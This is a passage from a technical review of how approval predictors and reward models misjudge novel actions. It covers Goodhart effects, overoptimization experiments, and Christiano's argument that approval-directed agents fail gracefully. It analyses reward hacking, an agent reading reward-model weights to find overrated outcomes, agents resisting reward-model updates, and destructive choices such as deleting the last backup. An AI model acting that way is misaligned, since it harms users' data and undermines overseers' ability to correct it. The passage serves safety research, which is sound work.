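Hu and Tang could estimate how much to shrink the winners' apparent advantage because each version of the instructions had answered many separate questions, so they could measure how noisy its score was. With 16 selection questions, this shrinkage reduced the average overestimate from 5.0 points to 0.6. A single approval score comes with no comparable information about its error. Even in their setting, an acceptance rule based on posterior means didn't lead to better final results than keeping the version with the best score.

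### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are fairly benign because very large ones are so rare. An error above four standard deviations is about 700 times less likely than one above two. Large errors are much more common with a heavy-tailed distribution, which is one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For example, if the probability that an error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x², an error above 2x is only four times less likely than one above x.

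Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this difference does to an agent that selects hard. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Suppose true approval A and the error e are independent, and the agent picks at random among actions that score at least t. If the error is heavy-tailed and true approval has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

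E[A | A + e ≥ t] → E[A] as t grows.

If the error has a heavy enough tail, nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error, so in the limit the agent does no better than if it had ignored the scores. If the tail is light enough and true approval has no upper limit, the average true approval of the selected actions grows without bound. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the rate for normal distributions. When true approval varies more than the error and the two are independent, a fraction a/(a + b) of an extreme score reflects true approval, where a is the variance of true approval and b that of the error. If a is three times b, that fraction is three quarters.

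Heavy tails also undermine a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Let p(t) be the original model's probability of producing an output that scores above t. If training raises this probability to c/t, the average score goes up by about c, and the penalty is roughly

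(c/t) ln(1/p(t)).

For a normal distribution, ln(1/p(t)) grows like t²/2, so the penalty rises with t. For a heavy tail such as 1/t², ln(1/p(t)) grows only like 2 ln t, and the penalty goes to zero as t increases. The model can then get a very high average score by producing a few extremely overrated outputs while barely changing its original behaviour.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found no extreme outliers. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. These results suggest that the models' errors have light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so larger outliers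 may exist.

Even light-tailed errors can make selection fail if they depend on the kind of action. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. A score of 6 or more could come from an exceptional option, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or from an average option with an error of 6 or more, which has a probability of about one in 740. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options therefore falls back to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where true value is lowest. Selection then drives true value to its minimum.

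The example of mediocre options with noisy scores closely resembles the situation of an agent comparing well-understood good actions with poorly understood bad ones. Capping scores at 1 would rule out enormous errors but wouldn't help in the worked example, where a novel action needs a score of only 0.80 to be chosen.

### What a low test error guarantees

A developer would normally check a predictor by measuring its error on ratings that it hasn't seen. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when such a test guarantees that an agent using the predictor will choose well. Let D be the distribution of the rated situations and actions, and let the average error, as a share of the rating scale, be at most ε:

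E_D[ |Â(s,a) − A(s,a)| ] / range(A) ≤ ε.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the true approval it earns. The researchers measure how bad a policy is by its regret,

Reg(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Let π̂ be the policy that is optimal according to the predictor.

The positive result assumes a fixed distribution D that gives every possible pair (s,a) some probability. For any tolerance L above zero, there is then an ε small enough that every predictor with an average error of at most ε leads to Reg(π̂) < L. In the negative result, ε is fixed first. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and the actions it takes make up less than a share ε of the ratings, then there is a predictor that has an average error of at most ε but makes that policy optimal.

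The two results are consistent because the required ε depends on D. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient bound proportional to L and to the probability of the rarest pair in D. With a million equally common pairs and a tolerated regret L of 0.1, the average error would have to be below one ten-millionth of the rating scale. An action that is novel in the strict sense has probability zero under D, so the bound is zero and no test error is low enough to meet it.

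Suppose deleting the last copy of a backup accounts for one in 2,000 rated actions. A predictor that rates this action 1 instead of 0, but is otherwise perfect, has an average error of 0.0005. It would do very well in any test on similar data, yet an agent that always chose the highest-rated action could delete the backup at every opportunity.

Collecting ratings more cleverly doesn't always solve the problem. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no actions in common, the actions of at least one of them must receive a share of the ratings no larger than ε, whatever the developer collects. Fluri's summary argues that chatbots are in this position, because a harmful answer can be written in countless styles. One example is a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji, which hardly any training set would contain. The paper extends the negative result to RLHF with a KL penalty, if the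 original model gives a low enough probability to some bad answers.

All of this is worst-case analysis. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one predictor that passes the test leads to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce it. Explicit examples are easy to build. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a simple linear model whose error on past data can be arbitrarily small, but which predicts a large benefit from a treatment that has no effect. The theorem does not establish how often ordinary training produces predictors like these. That depends on how networks extrapolate, and according to Fluri's summary, they often do better than the worst case.

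### Why one-step approval doesn't compound the error

Researchers in reinforcement learning encountered a more dramatic form of the selection effect some years ago. In offline reinforcement learning an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions, so it has to estimate the value of actions that nobody tried. It usually learns a function Q(s,a), the total future reward expected after taking a in s, by moving each estimate towards

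r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The target contains the function's own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave an agent a million steps recorded from an expert controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The agent soon preferred actions that the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The researchers note that errors on untried actions aren't necessarily positive, but taking the maximum picks out the positive ones, and bootstrapping then passes them on to the estimates for earlier situations. If the maximum adds an overestimate δ at every update, the error in Q builds up to γδ/(1 − γ), or 99δ when γ is 0.99.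 It can grow further if δ increases during training.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of bootstrapping from that of wrong rewards. Their agent practised in a learned simulation, and its value estimates exploded. Overestimated rewards would have had to reach about 100 million per step to explain this, but the rewards the agent received stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. The method failed even when the researchers replaced the learned simulation with a perfect one. The inflation came from value estimates for some situations, which the agent used as training targets but never corrected.

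A predictor of one-step approval avoids this feedback because it is trained on the overseer's ratings instead of its own estimates, so an overestimate for one action doesn't spread to earlier ones. But the agent still picks the action with the highest Â, so it still favours overrated actions, as in the worked example, which involves only a single step. Farquhar and colleagues, who train agents on one-step approval, make the same distinction. Their method removes the incentive for reward hacking that takes several steps, such as first writing trivial tests for a program and then passing them, but it can't prevent single-step reward hacking, where one bad action gets a high reward.

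### Agents that plan

An agent that can keep interacting with the world may correct its overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent which overrates an unfamiliar action will try it, observe the result, and learn the true value. Similarly, a developer can have the overseer rate the agent's new actions and add those ratings to the predictor's training data.

Jenner argues in *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* that this correction can come too late for an agent that plans. He optimistically assumes a perfect but expensive source of ratings, a reward model trained on those ratings while the agent learns, and an agent that actually tries to maximise the reward model's output. Such an agent can use its knowledge of the world to work out a high-scoring course of action without having tried any part of it. For example, it might read the reward model's weights,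 compute which situations would get an extremely high score, and look for a way to bring them about. If the first attempt is catastrophic, there is no chance to collect a rating and fix the model.

He expects such plans to exist because there are so many possible inputs. When researchers search for the image that a classifier scores as most dog-like, they get a strange pattern that isn't a picture of a dog. Most functions that fit the training data will give some odd input a higher score than any normal one. In the worked example, N is the number of actions the agent considers, and a planner can consider millions while carrying out only one.

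Part of the argument assumes an agent that values future reward. Jenner notes that such an agent may try to stop people from updating the reward model, since an update would lower its score. An approval-directed agent has no such motive, because it considers only the predicted approval of its next action. It would disable the updates only if the predictor rated doing so highly, as it might any other novel action.

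Jenner is unsure how serious the problem will be. More capable reward models might be robust enough on all inputs, but he thinks that is a lot to require and that the problem probably needs a deliberate solution. He also doubts that averaging over many plausible reward functions would be enough, since all of them may overrate the same unfamiliar outcome. The argument includes no estimate of how much real reward models overrate what a search finds, which experiments would have to measure.

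### One proposal at a time

A gate is less exposed to the selection effect, because it scores one proposal instead of choosing the best of many. If the program that proposes actions isn't influenced by the predictor, it has no tendency to propose overrated ones. Suppose a gate passes any action that scores at least 0.80, and the novel actions are those of the worked example. Each has a 2.3% chance of passing. Those that pass are still overrated by 0.59 on average, because only a large error could have raised their scores to 0.80.

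How often a passed action is a mistake also depends on what the agent proposes. Let p be the share of proposals that the overseer would accept, u the share of those that pass, and f the share of unacceptable proposals that pass. The share of passed actions that are acceptable is

pu / (pu + (1 − p)f).

If the gate passes 95% of acceptable proposals (u = 0.95) and 2.3% of unacceptable ones (f = 0.023), and 90% of all proposals are acceptable, then 99.7% of those it passes are acceptable. If only 5% of all proposals are acceptable, that share drops to 68%, and almost a third of the gate's approvals are false.

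The selection effect returns when the agent can make repeated attempts. If it responds to each refusal by proposing another novel action, the chance that one passes is 21% within ten attempts and 90% within a hundred. These figures are the same as before because waiting for a score above 0.80 is the same search, done one action at a time. This happens even if the agent can't see the scores and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Resubmitting an identical action doesn't raise the chance of passing if the predictor always gives it the same score, and rewordings that share most of their error raise it less than new ideas do.

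Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this with programs instead of approvals. They had language models write solutions to coding problems until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked the accepted solutions with a much more thorough set. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the limited tests. More attempts couldn't remove these false positives, so even with unlimited attempts some weak models remained less accurate than a strong model with one attempt. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar gap between automatic and manual grading of mathematical solutions, and the gap persisted as the number of samples grew.

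Retrying also concentrates the attempts on the hardest tasks, where acceptable proposals are rare and a pass is more likely to be a mistake. Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong program that passed as a loss of between 0 and 8. With a realistic loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For a weak model whose mistakes outweighed its successes, the best number could be zero.

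## What have experiments on reward models measured?

An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will tend to choose overrated actions even if the predictor's errors average zero. An experiment that examines only top-scoring outputs therefore can't show that a predictor overestimates approval of novel outputs on average. To test for that bias, researchers have to score outputs that weren't selected for their scores and compare those scores with the truth. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, nearly all on text, and the two kinds have produced somewhat different results.

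### The overoptimization curve

Measuring a reward model's errors takes many ratings, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human overseer with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 language model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. In the notation used above, the gold score is A and the proxy score is Â.

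They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.2 for ten answers, 2.4 for a thousand and 3.2 for 60,000. They set the average score before optimisation to zero, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. The gold score R then followed

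R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and halving β doubles both the gain at the peak and the d at which it occurs, if α stays the same. The gain falls slowly after the peak. If a proxy's curve peaks at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that choosing from 60,000 loses only about 9% of the gain, and that losing all of it would take about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning needed a larger d than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect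 as stopping the training early.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. They suspect that optimisation pushes the answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

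This explanation is plausible, but the curve doesn't show that proxies overrate unfamiliar answers on average. True approval also fell in the disk example, where only the novel actions had errors and those errors averaged zero. A falling curve is evidence that errors differ between kinds of output and that optimisation selects overrated outputs.

Later work extended the curve to other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard.

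Gao and colleagues' proxies hardly beat guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data helped, but they found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of candidates for the proxy to choose from, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. The gain in gold score at that number rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. A formula with ln M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

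In these best-of-n experiments, the same language model wrote both the candidates and the training answers, so the winners were rare but of a familiar kind. The results therefore mostly measure the selection effect. An agent that proposes a type of action nobody has rated could do better or worse than the curves show.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared a proxy reward model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar responses. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B on 57,000 comparisons to make a gold reward model, then used it to label 30,000 comparisons for training proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Finally, they trained the language model Alpaca-7B using a proxy as the reward, and collected all the responses it wrote during training.

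The researchers called a response supported if each of its tokens (words or pieces of words) was a plausible continuation according to a model of the reward-training data, and unsupported otherwise. They paired each response with the original Alpaca's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. In three runs, the two models agreed on 76%, 72% and 75% of pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data. They agreed on only 58%, 62% and 59% of pairs with unsupported responses. Guessing would give 50%, so the proxy's advantage over guessing was about 60% smaller for unsupported responses than for supported ones.

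These figures don't show whether the proxy scored a response too high or too low when it disagreed with the gold model. Other tests under distribution shift have the same limitation. Clymer and colleagues counted correct choices. Razin and colleagues did the same for reward models built from six language models, which they tested on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish.

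Dai and colleagues also did not separate novelty from selection. Training pushed Alpaca towards responses with high proxy scores, so when the two models disagreed, the proxy probably preferred the newer response in most cases. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so on average they had gone through more selection than supported ones. A cleaner test would use unsupported responses from a source that had never been trained against the proxy.

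Their remedy, behaviour-supported policy optimization, gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training and does not change the value of supported tokens. The gold score kept rising with this method, but eventually fell with most of the other methods they tried.

### Overestimation without selection

The sign of an error is easier to measure for a process reward model, which scores a partial solution after each step. Its score can be used to estimate the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. Researchers can check this estimate by having a language model finish the same partial solution many times and counting how often the answer is right.

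In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the success predicted by two process reward models with how often partial solutions actually succeeded. Qwen-PRM was trained on a mixture of human and automatic labels, and Shepherd-PRM on automatic labels alone. The test problems came from MATH500, which is similar to the training data, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which are harder and less familiar. The researchers scored partial solutions as the language models produced them, without selecting those with high scores. The reward models tended to overestimate success, most strongly with weak language models and on the AIME problems. Some errors clustered near +1, meaning that the reward model predicted almost certain success for partial solutions that almost never succeeded. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald,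 2026) also reports overestimation, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because Greenewald worked on both papers.

These overestimates arose without selection for high scores, but the unfamiliar problems were also the hard ones. A score can't be much too low when the solution has almost no chance of success. A predictor that gave every unfamiliar solution 0.5 would overrate one with a 10% chance of success by 0.4 and underrate one with a 90% chance by the same amount, but a test on hard problems would reveal only the overestimates. But a habit of giving unfamiliar solutions middling scores can't explain the errors near +1, because those require very high scores.

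Part of the error may come from whose success the labels describe. The chance of finishing a solution correctly depends on the language model that continues it, and as Park and colleagues note, the reward model isn't told which one that is. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separated this problem from ordinary prediction error. Let r be the score of a partial solution, q₁ the success rate of the model that generated the training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the model now solving the problem. Then

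r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the score is 0.7, the first model succeeds 60% of the time, and the second succeeds 30% of the time. The total error is then 0.4, of which 0.1 is error in predicting what the labels measured and 0.3 comes from the change of solver.

Qiao and colleagues trained a reward model on partial solutions to visual mathematics problems, starting from InternVL3-8B, a model that handles images and text. They left one collection, Geometry3K, out of the training data so that it would be unfamiliar. They then measured the reward model's errors by comparing its scores with the success rates of the solver used to produce the labels. The errors were centred on zero on a familiar collection and were substantially larger on Geometry3K. The researchers take this as a sign of unreliability rather than a consistent bias in one direction.

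They then had a much weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, finish each partial solution 16 times. They had again chosen the partial solutions without regard to their scores. The scores were too high on average even on a familiar collection, UniGeo, and more so on an unfamiliar one, MathVision. But the larger overestimate on MathVision isn't necessarily due to poor extrapolation, because the weak solver may fall further behind the strong one there, which would increase the second term.

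An approval predictor can make the same mistake. Suppose the developer approved dozens of database changes because she trusted the agent that proposed them, then switched to a cheaper, less capable agent. A predictor whose only input is the description of a change will still predict approval for similar commands, because the description doesn't include which agent proposed them.

### Every possible one-word answer

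In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Instead of selecting answers to test, they scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. These included words in many languages, word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Developers train such reward models on comparisons of whole responses, so most of these answers must have been far from the training data.

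In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored 4.6, about seven standard deviations above the average of −5.3, while the lowest-scoring tokens were only about three standard deviations below the average. In another model, many of the lowest-scoring tokens were code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Love is a reasonable answer to the question, a piece of code isn't, and a typical meaningless answer scored poorly, so there is no general lean towards approval here.

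The researchers then searched for high-scoring answers with an algorithm that starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. In the smallest model, using the same question, it found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, twice as much as the best single words. When they asked for the best thing ever without the one-word limit, a search produced a string that scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Many of the other top-scoring strings weren't grammatical either.

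A single reward model can therefore give most strange inputs low scores and a few very high ones. If an approval predictor had this pattern, a novel action drawn at random would usually be blocked, but an agent that compares many novel actions would be much more likely to find one with a very high score.

### Scores that are too low

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning reveal little about underestimates. An underrated output is rarely chosen, so it hardly affects the average score of the chosen outputs. This is probably one reason the literature contains more reports of overestimation.

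Christian and colleagues looked for errors in both directions by comparing their ten reward models' rankings with a human ranking from a website where users choose between two items, which can be things, people or concepts. The site had recorded 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among about 7,500 items. The models' rankings correlated only moderately with the human ranking (0.29 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

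Some of the gaps were large. The website's users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Sex" was about 70th for the users and 2,023rd for the models. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe, and that the models therefore learned to associate the words themselves with rejection. Hate-speech detectors have made similar mistakes, flagging harmless text because it contains a word such as "mosque". The same mistake in an approval predictor would cause a harmless action to be refused because it resembles actions that overseers reject, as in the example of compressing log files.

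The models also erred in the other direction. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. The models agreed with users less about the worst 100 items than about the best 100. The website's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures along with the words, so some disagreement is expected.

Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones in at least seven of the ten models, whether the question was about the best, the greatest or the worst thing ever. When the researchers allowed for common words being more positive, the effect appeared in only two models for the best thing and five for the greatest, but in eight for the worst. An approval predictor with this bias would give an action a lower score if it was described in unusual words, even if the action itself was routine.

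The same predictor can also overrate answers to some problems and underrate answers to others. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge made by their company, FuturixAI. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model that outputs the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used it as the reward for training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 answers that the small model wrote during training, the judge's scores averaged 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. A conventional judge built on the same base model undervalued correct answers about twice as much.

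In a separate run, the researchers used only the 1,758 problems that the small model had mostly failed before training. The judge's average score was 0.28, which was 0.11 too high because only 17% of the answers were correct. The errors in the two runs would both occur if the judge's scores leaned towards a middling value, since it would then underrate answers when most were right and overrate them when most were wrong. Selection probably contributed little, since the researchers saw no sign in the main run that the small model was learning to exploit the judge.

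The harm from an underestimate depends on how the agent uses the predictor. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-n sampling with a reward model that only passes or rejects answers. Passing wrong answers limits the accuracy the agent can reach, as Stroebl and colleagues found with programs, while rejecting right ones only means that the agent needs more samples. An agent that chooses among many good actions can therefore miss a few with little harm, but when a gate judges a single proposal and wrongly rejects it, there is no other proposal to use.

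### Gold models, old models and text

When a gold model stands in for the overseer, the experiment measures how well one model predicts another. The two may make the same mistakes, which would make the measured error smaller than the error relative to human judgements. Gao and colleagues, whose gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3, give this as one reason their results might not carry over to human ratings. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the two roles, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since language models are trained on much of the same text. Dai and colleagues point out that human judgements also vary more than a model's. The studies of mathematics avoid most of these difficulties because an answer is either right or wrong, but correctness is a much simpler target than approval.

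The models were also small. The proxies in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters and the other reward models at most about 27 billion, so the exact error rates may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Gao and colleagues also assumed that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

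In all of the studies, the reward models scored text. An overrated essay or a wrong step in a proof does no damage by itself, and none of the researchers weighted errors by the harm that acting on them would cause. A predictor could have a small average error on unfamiliar text and still give a high score to deleting both copies of a backup.

The table lists the direction of the errors in each study. "Selected" means a search or training process had favoured outputs with high scores.

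| Study | Outputs scored | Sampled or selected | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers optimised against a proxy | Selected | Too high, increasingly so with more optimisation |
| Aouad and colleagues | Best of up to 8,192 answers | Selected | Too high beyond a peak, which more data raises slowly |
| Dai and colleagues | Responses with tokens unlike the training data | Selected | Not measured; accuracy fell from about 74% to 60% |
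| Park and colleagues | Partial solutions to harder problems | Sampled | Too high |
| Qiao and colleagues, same solver | Partial solutions to unfamiliar problems | Sampled | Larger errors, no stated direction |
| Qiao and colleagues, weaker solver | Partial solutions to familiar and unfamiliar problems | Sampled | Too high, more so on unfamiliar ones |
| Christian and colleagues, all tokens | Every one-word answer | Neither; all scored | Mostly low scores; some words underrated, others overrated |
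| Christian and colleagues, search | Strings found by an algorithm | Selected | Very high scores for ungrammatical strings |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Answers during training | Mildly selected | Slightly too low in the main run, too high on hard problems |

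## Do the mistakes waste effort or do harm?

When a predictor misjudges a novel action, the agent may do something useless, such as compressing a folder that can't shrink further, or something harmful, such as deleting both copies of a backup. Christiano expected most such mistakes to waste effort rather than do harm. His reasons are the main argument that approval-directed agents are safer than goal-directed ones.

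### The case for graceful failure

If Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's essay on Arbital, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, an agent that predicts his ratings will do lazy, mediocre work. It won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of his values, and someone should soon notice the problem, unless Hugh approved of actions that hide it. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous. Its users would change the goal if they knew about the error, so the agent has a reason to hide it.

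Christiano extends this argument, more tentatively, to other mistakes. If the designers define the wrong overseer, he expects a harmless failure, because a mistaken description of Hugh is unlikely to describe some other intelligent being with plans of its own. The agent may also misjudge what Hugh would approve, but Christiano doubts that this is a serious problem, since even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. He expects straightforward misunderstandings to leave the agent "inert rather than actively malicious".

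For deeper misunderstandings, Christiano relies on the action "consult Hugh". If Hugh would approve of being asked, an agent that predicts this will ask. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make the agent consult him even if it already knows what he wants. The agent will then also ask when it wrongly thinks it knows.

Asking the overseer prevents a mistake only if the predictor scores asking above the mistaken action. If it gives asking 0.85 and a harmful novel action 0.93, the agent takes the harmful action, and nothing in the scores reveals the error.

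Christiano found the idea of a predictor that learns only from examples promising, but he wouldn't have used one in a high-stakes situation. One of his worries in the Arbital essay was that someone other than Hugh, the overseer, might enter ratings. He suggested giving the agent other facts about approval as well as the examples.

### Errors that are small everywhere

The claim that small mistakes have small costs has a simple mathematical version. Suppose that the predictor's error on every candidate action is at most ε in either direction. With a* again the highest-scoring action and a° the one that the overseer would really rate highest,

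A(a*) ≥ Â(a*) − ε ≥ Â(a°) − ε ≥ A(a°) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because a* has the highest score. If ε is 0.05, the agent's choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, however many candidates it compares. Such an agent might clear the second-best cache, but it wouldn't do anything the overseer strongly disapproves of while a good option is available.

The bound depends on the largest error, so a small average error isn't enough. If the predictor is accurate to within 0.05 on familiar actions but overrates one novel action by 0.9, then ε is 0.9 and the guarantee is worthless on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest errors will probably occur on novel actions, where past ratings constrain the predictor least.

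An apathetic overseer who rates superficially will judge actions with obvious effects fairly well but actions with hidden effects badly. Suppose the developer with the full disk approves deletions after a glance at the folder's name. She will approve deleting a folder called "old_backup" whether or not another copy exists, and an agent that has learned from her will delete it even when it holds the last copy. Christiano's example therefore also assumes that actions that look fine at a glance are mostly harmless.

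### Harm without a harmful aim

An agent can do harm without malicious aims if one of its candidate actions is harmful, that action scores highest, and the agent is able to carry it out. The agent that deletes both copies of the backup does so because it predicts the developer would like the result.

The lack of a harmful goal limits the damage. An agent with a wrong goal may combine many actions to reach it, work around obstacles and hide what it is doing. An approval-directed agent chooses each action separately, so a mistake gives it no motive to hide what it did. But it may repeat the mistake whenever a similar situation arises, and some commands are very destructive even when run only once.

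Whether a mistake does harm also depends on the quality of the candidates. Most strings aren't valid commands, so an agent that chose among random strings would mostly produce error messages. When Christian and colleagues searched for text that reward models overrate, many of the best strings were ungrammatical. Such a string would probably do nothing if run as a command, so Christiano's prediction of inert failure seems right here. But a coding agent gets its candidates from a language model that writes working commands, so the overrated candidates usually work too. As these models improve, fewer of the predictor's mistakes will end in a harmless error message.

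Christiano recognised that an agent searching for high approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. In his Arbital essay, he proposes that the agent also take a step in its reasoning only if Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool him, so this should prevent deliberate exploitation if the agent correctly predicts his view of its reasoning. However, comparing many candidate actions is enough to find overrated ones, and Hugh might well approve of a thorough comparison. The agent can also mispredict which reasoning steps Hugh would approve of, especially when the reasoning is unfamiliar.

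### Putting a price on mistakes

Accurate predictions can also lead to a reckless choice if the ratings don't reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's bridge example, Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold, and he rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. A needless detour and a fall into the river would both get 0, so the agent chooses the action most likely to be best and drives across despite a 1% chance of collapse.

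Christiano suggests two changes and thinks Hugh should probably make both. Hugh can judge the action by what the agent knew, giving crossing a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. The agent in the example isn't sure, so it expects a low rating for crossing and takes the detour.

Hugh can also scale his ratings to the consequences. Suppose he rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and a needless detour 1 − c, where c is a small penalty for the delay. If the bridge would have collapsed, he rates the detour at least as highly. With a 1% chance of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour whenever c is less than 0.01. For example, if the delay is only a thousandth as bad as a collapse, the detour has an expected rating of at least 0.999.

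The same reasoning gives the right threshold for a gate. Let p be the probability that the overseer would accept an action. Let b be the benefit of carrying out an action that she would accept, and L the loss from carrying out one that she would reject, both compared with blocking it. On average, letting the action through is worth

pb − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if

p > L / (b + L).

The threshold is 0.5 if the loss equals the benefit and 0.99 if the loss is 99 times the benefit. In the bridge example, b is c and L is 1 − c, so the threshold is 1 − c, and crossing is worthwhile only if 1 − c is less than 0.99.

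A predictor that falls back on an approval rate of 97% for actions it can't place should therefore not pass them when L = 99b. Even if 0.97 were the right probability, letting such an action through would be worth

0.97b − 0.03 × 99b = −2b

on average. If the overseer would accept only half of all novel actions, the average loss would be 49b.

No single threshold suits every action. Deleting a build cache by mistake wastes the few minutes it takes to rebuild, while deleting the last backup could destroy months of work. The most dangerous actions also require a higher probability of approval than an approval log can support, especially when the log contains no similar actions. Even if the overseer has accepted every similar action in the log, and those actions are independent, there must be about 300 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that she would reject fewer than 1% of such actions.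 If L is 9,999 times b, the threshold is 0.9999 and there must be about 30,000.

Scaling the ratings doesn't fix a wrong probability either. Suppose the agent comes to an unfamiliar type of bridge, and Hugh would rate a detour 0.995. The agent estimates a 0.1% chance of collapse, but the true chance is 5%. It expects a rating of 0.999 for crossing, so it crosses, although the true average is 0.95. Christiano's changes make an agent careful about risks it knows about, but an optimistic error on a novel action may keep it from recognizing the risk.

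### Learned blockers in games

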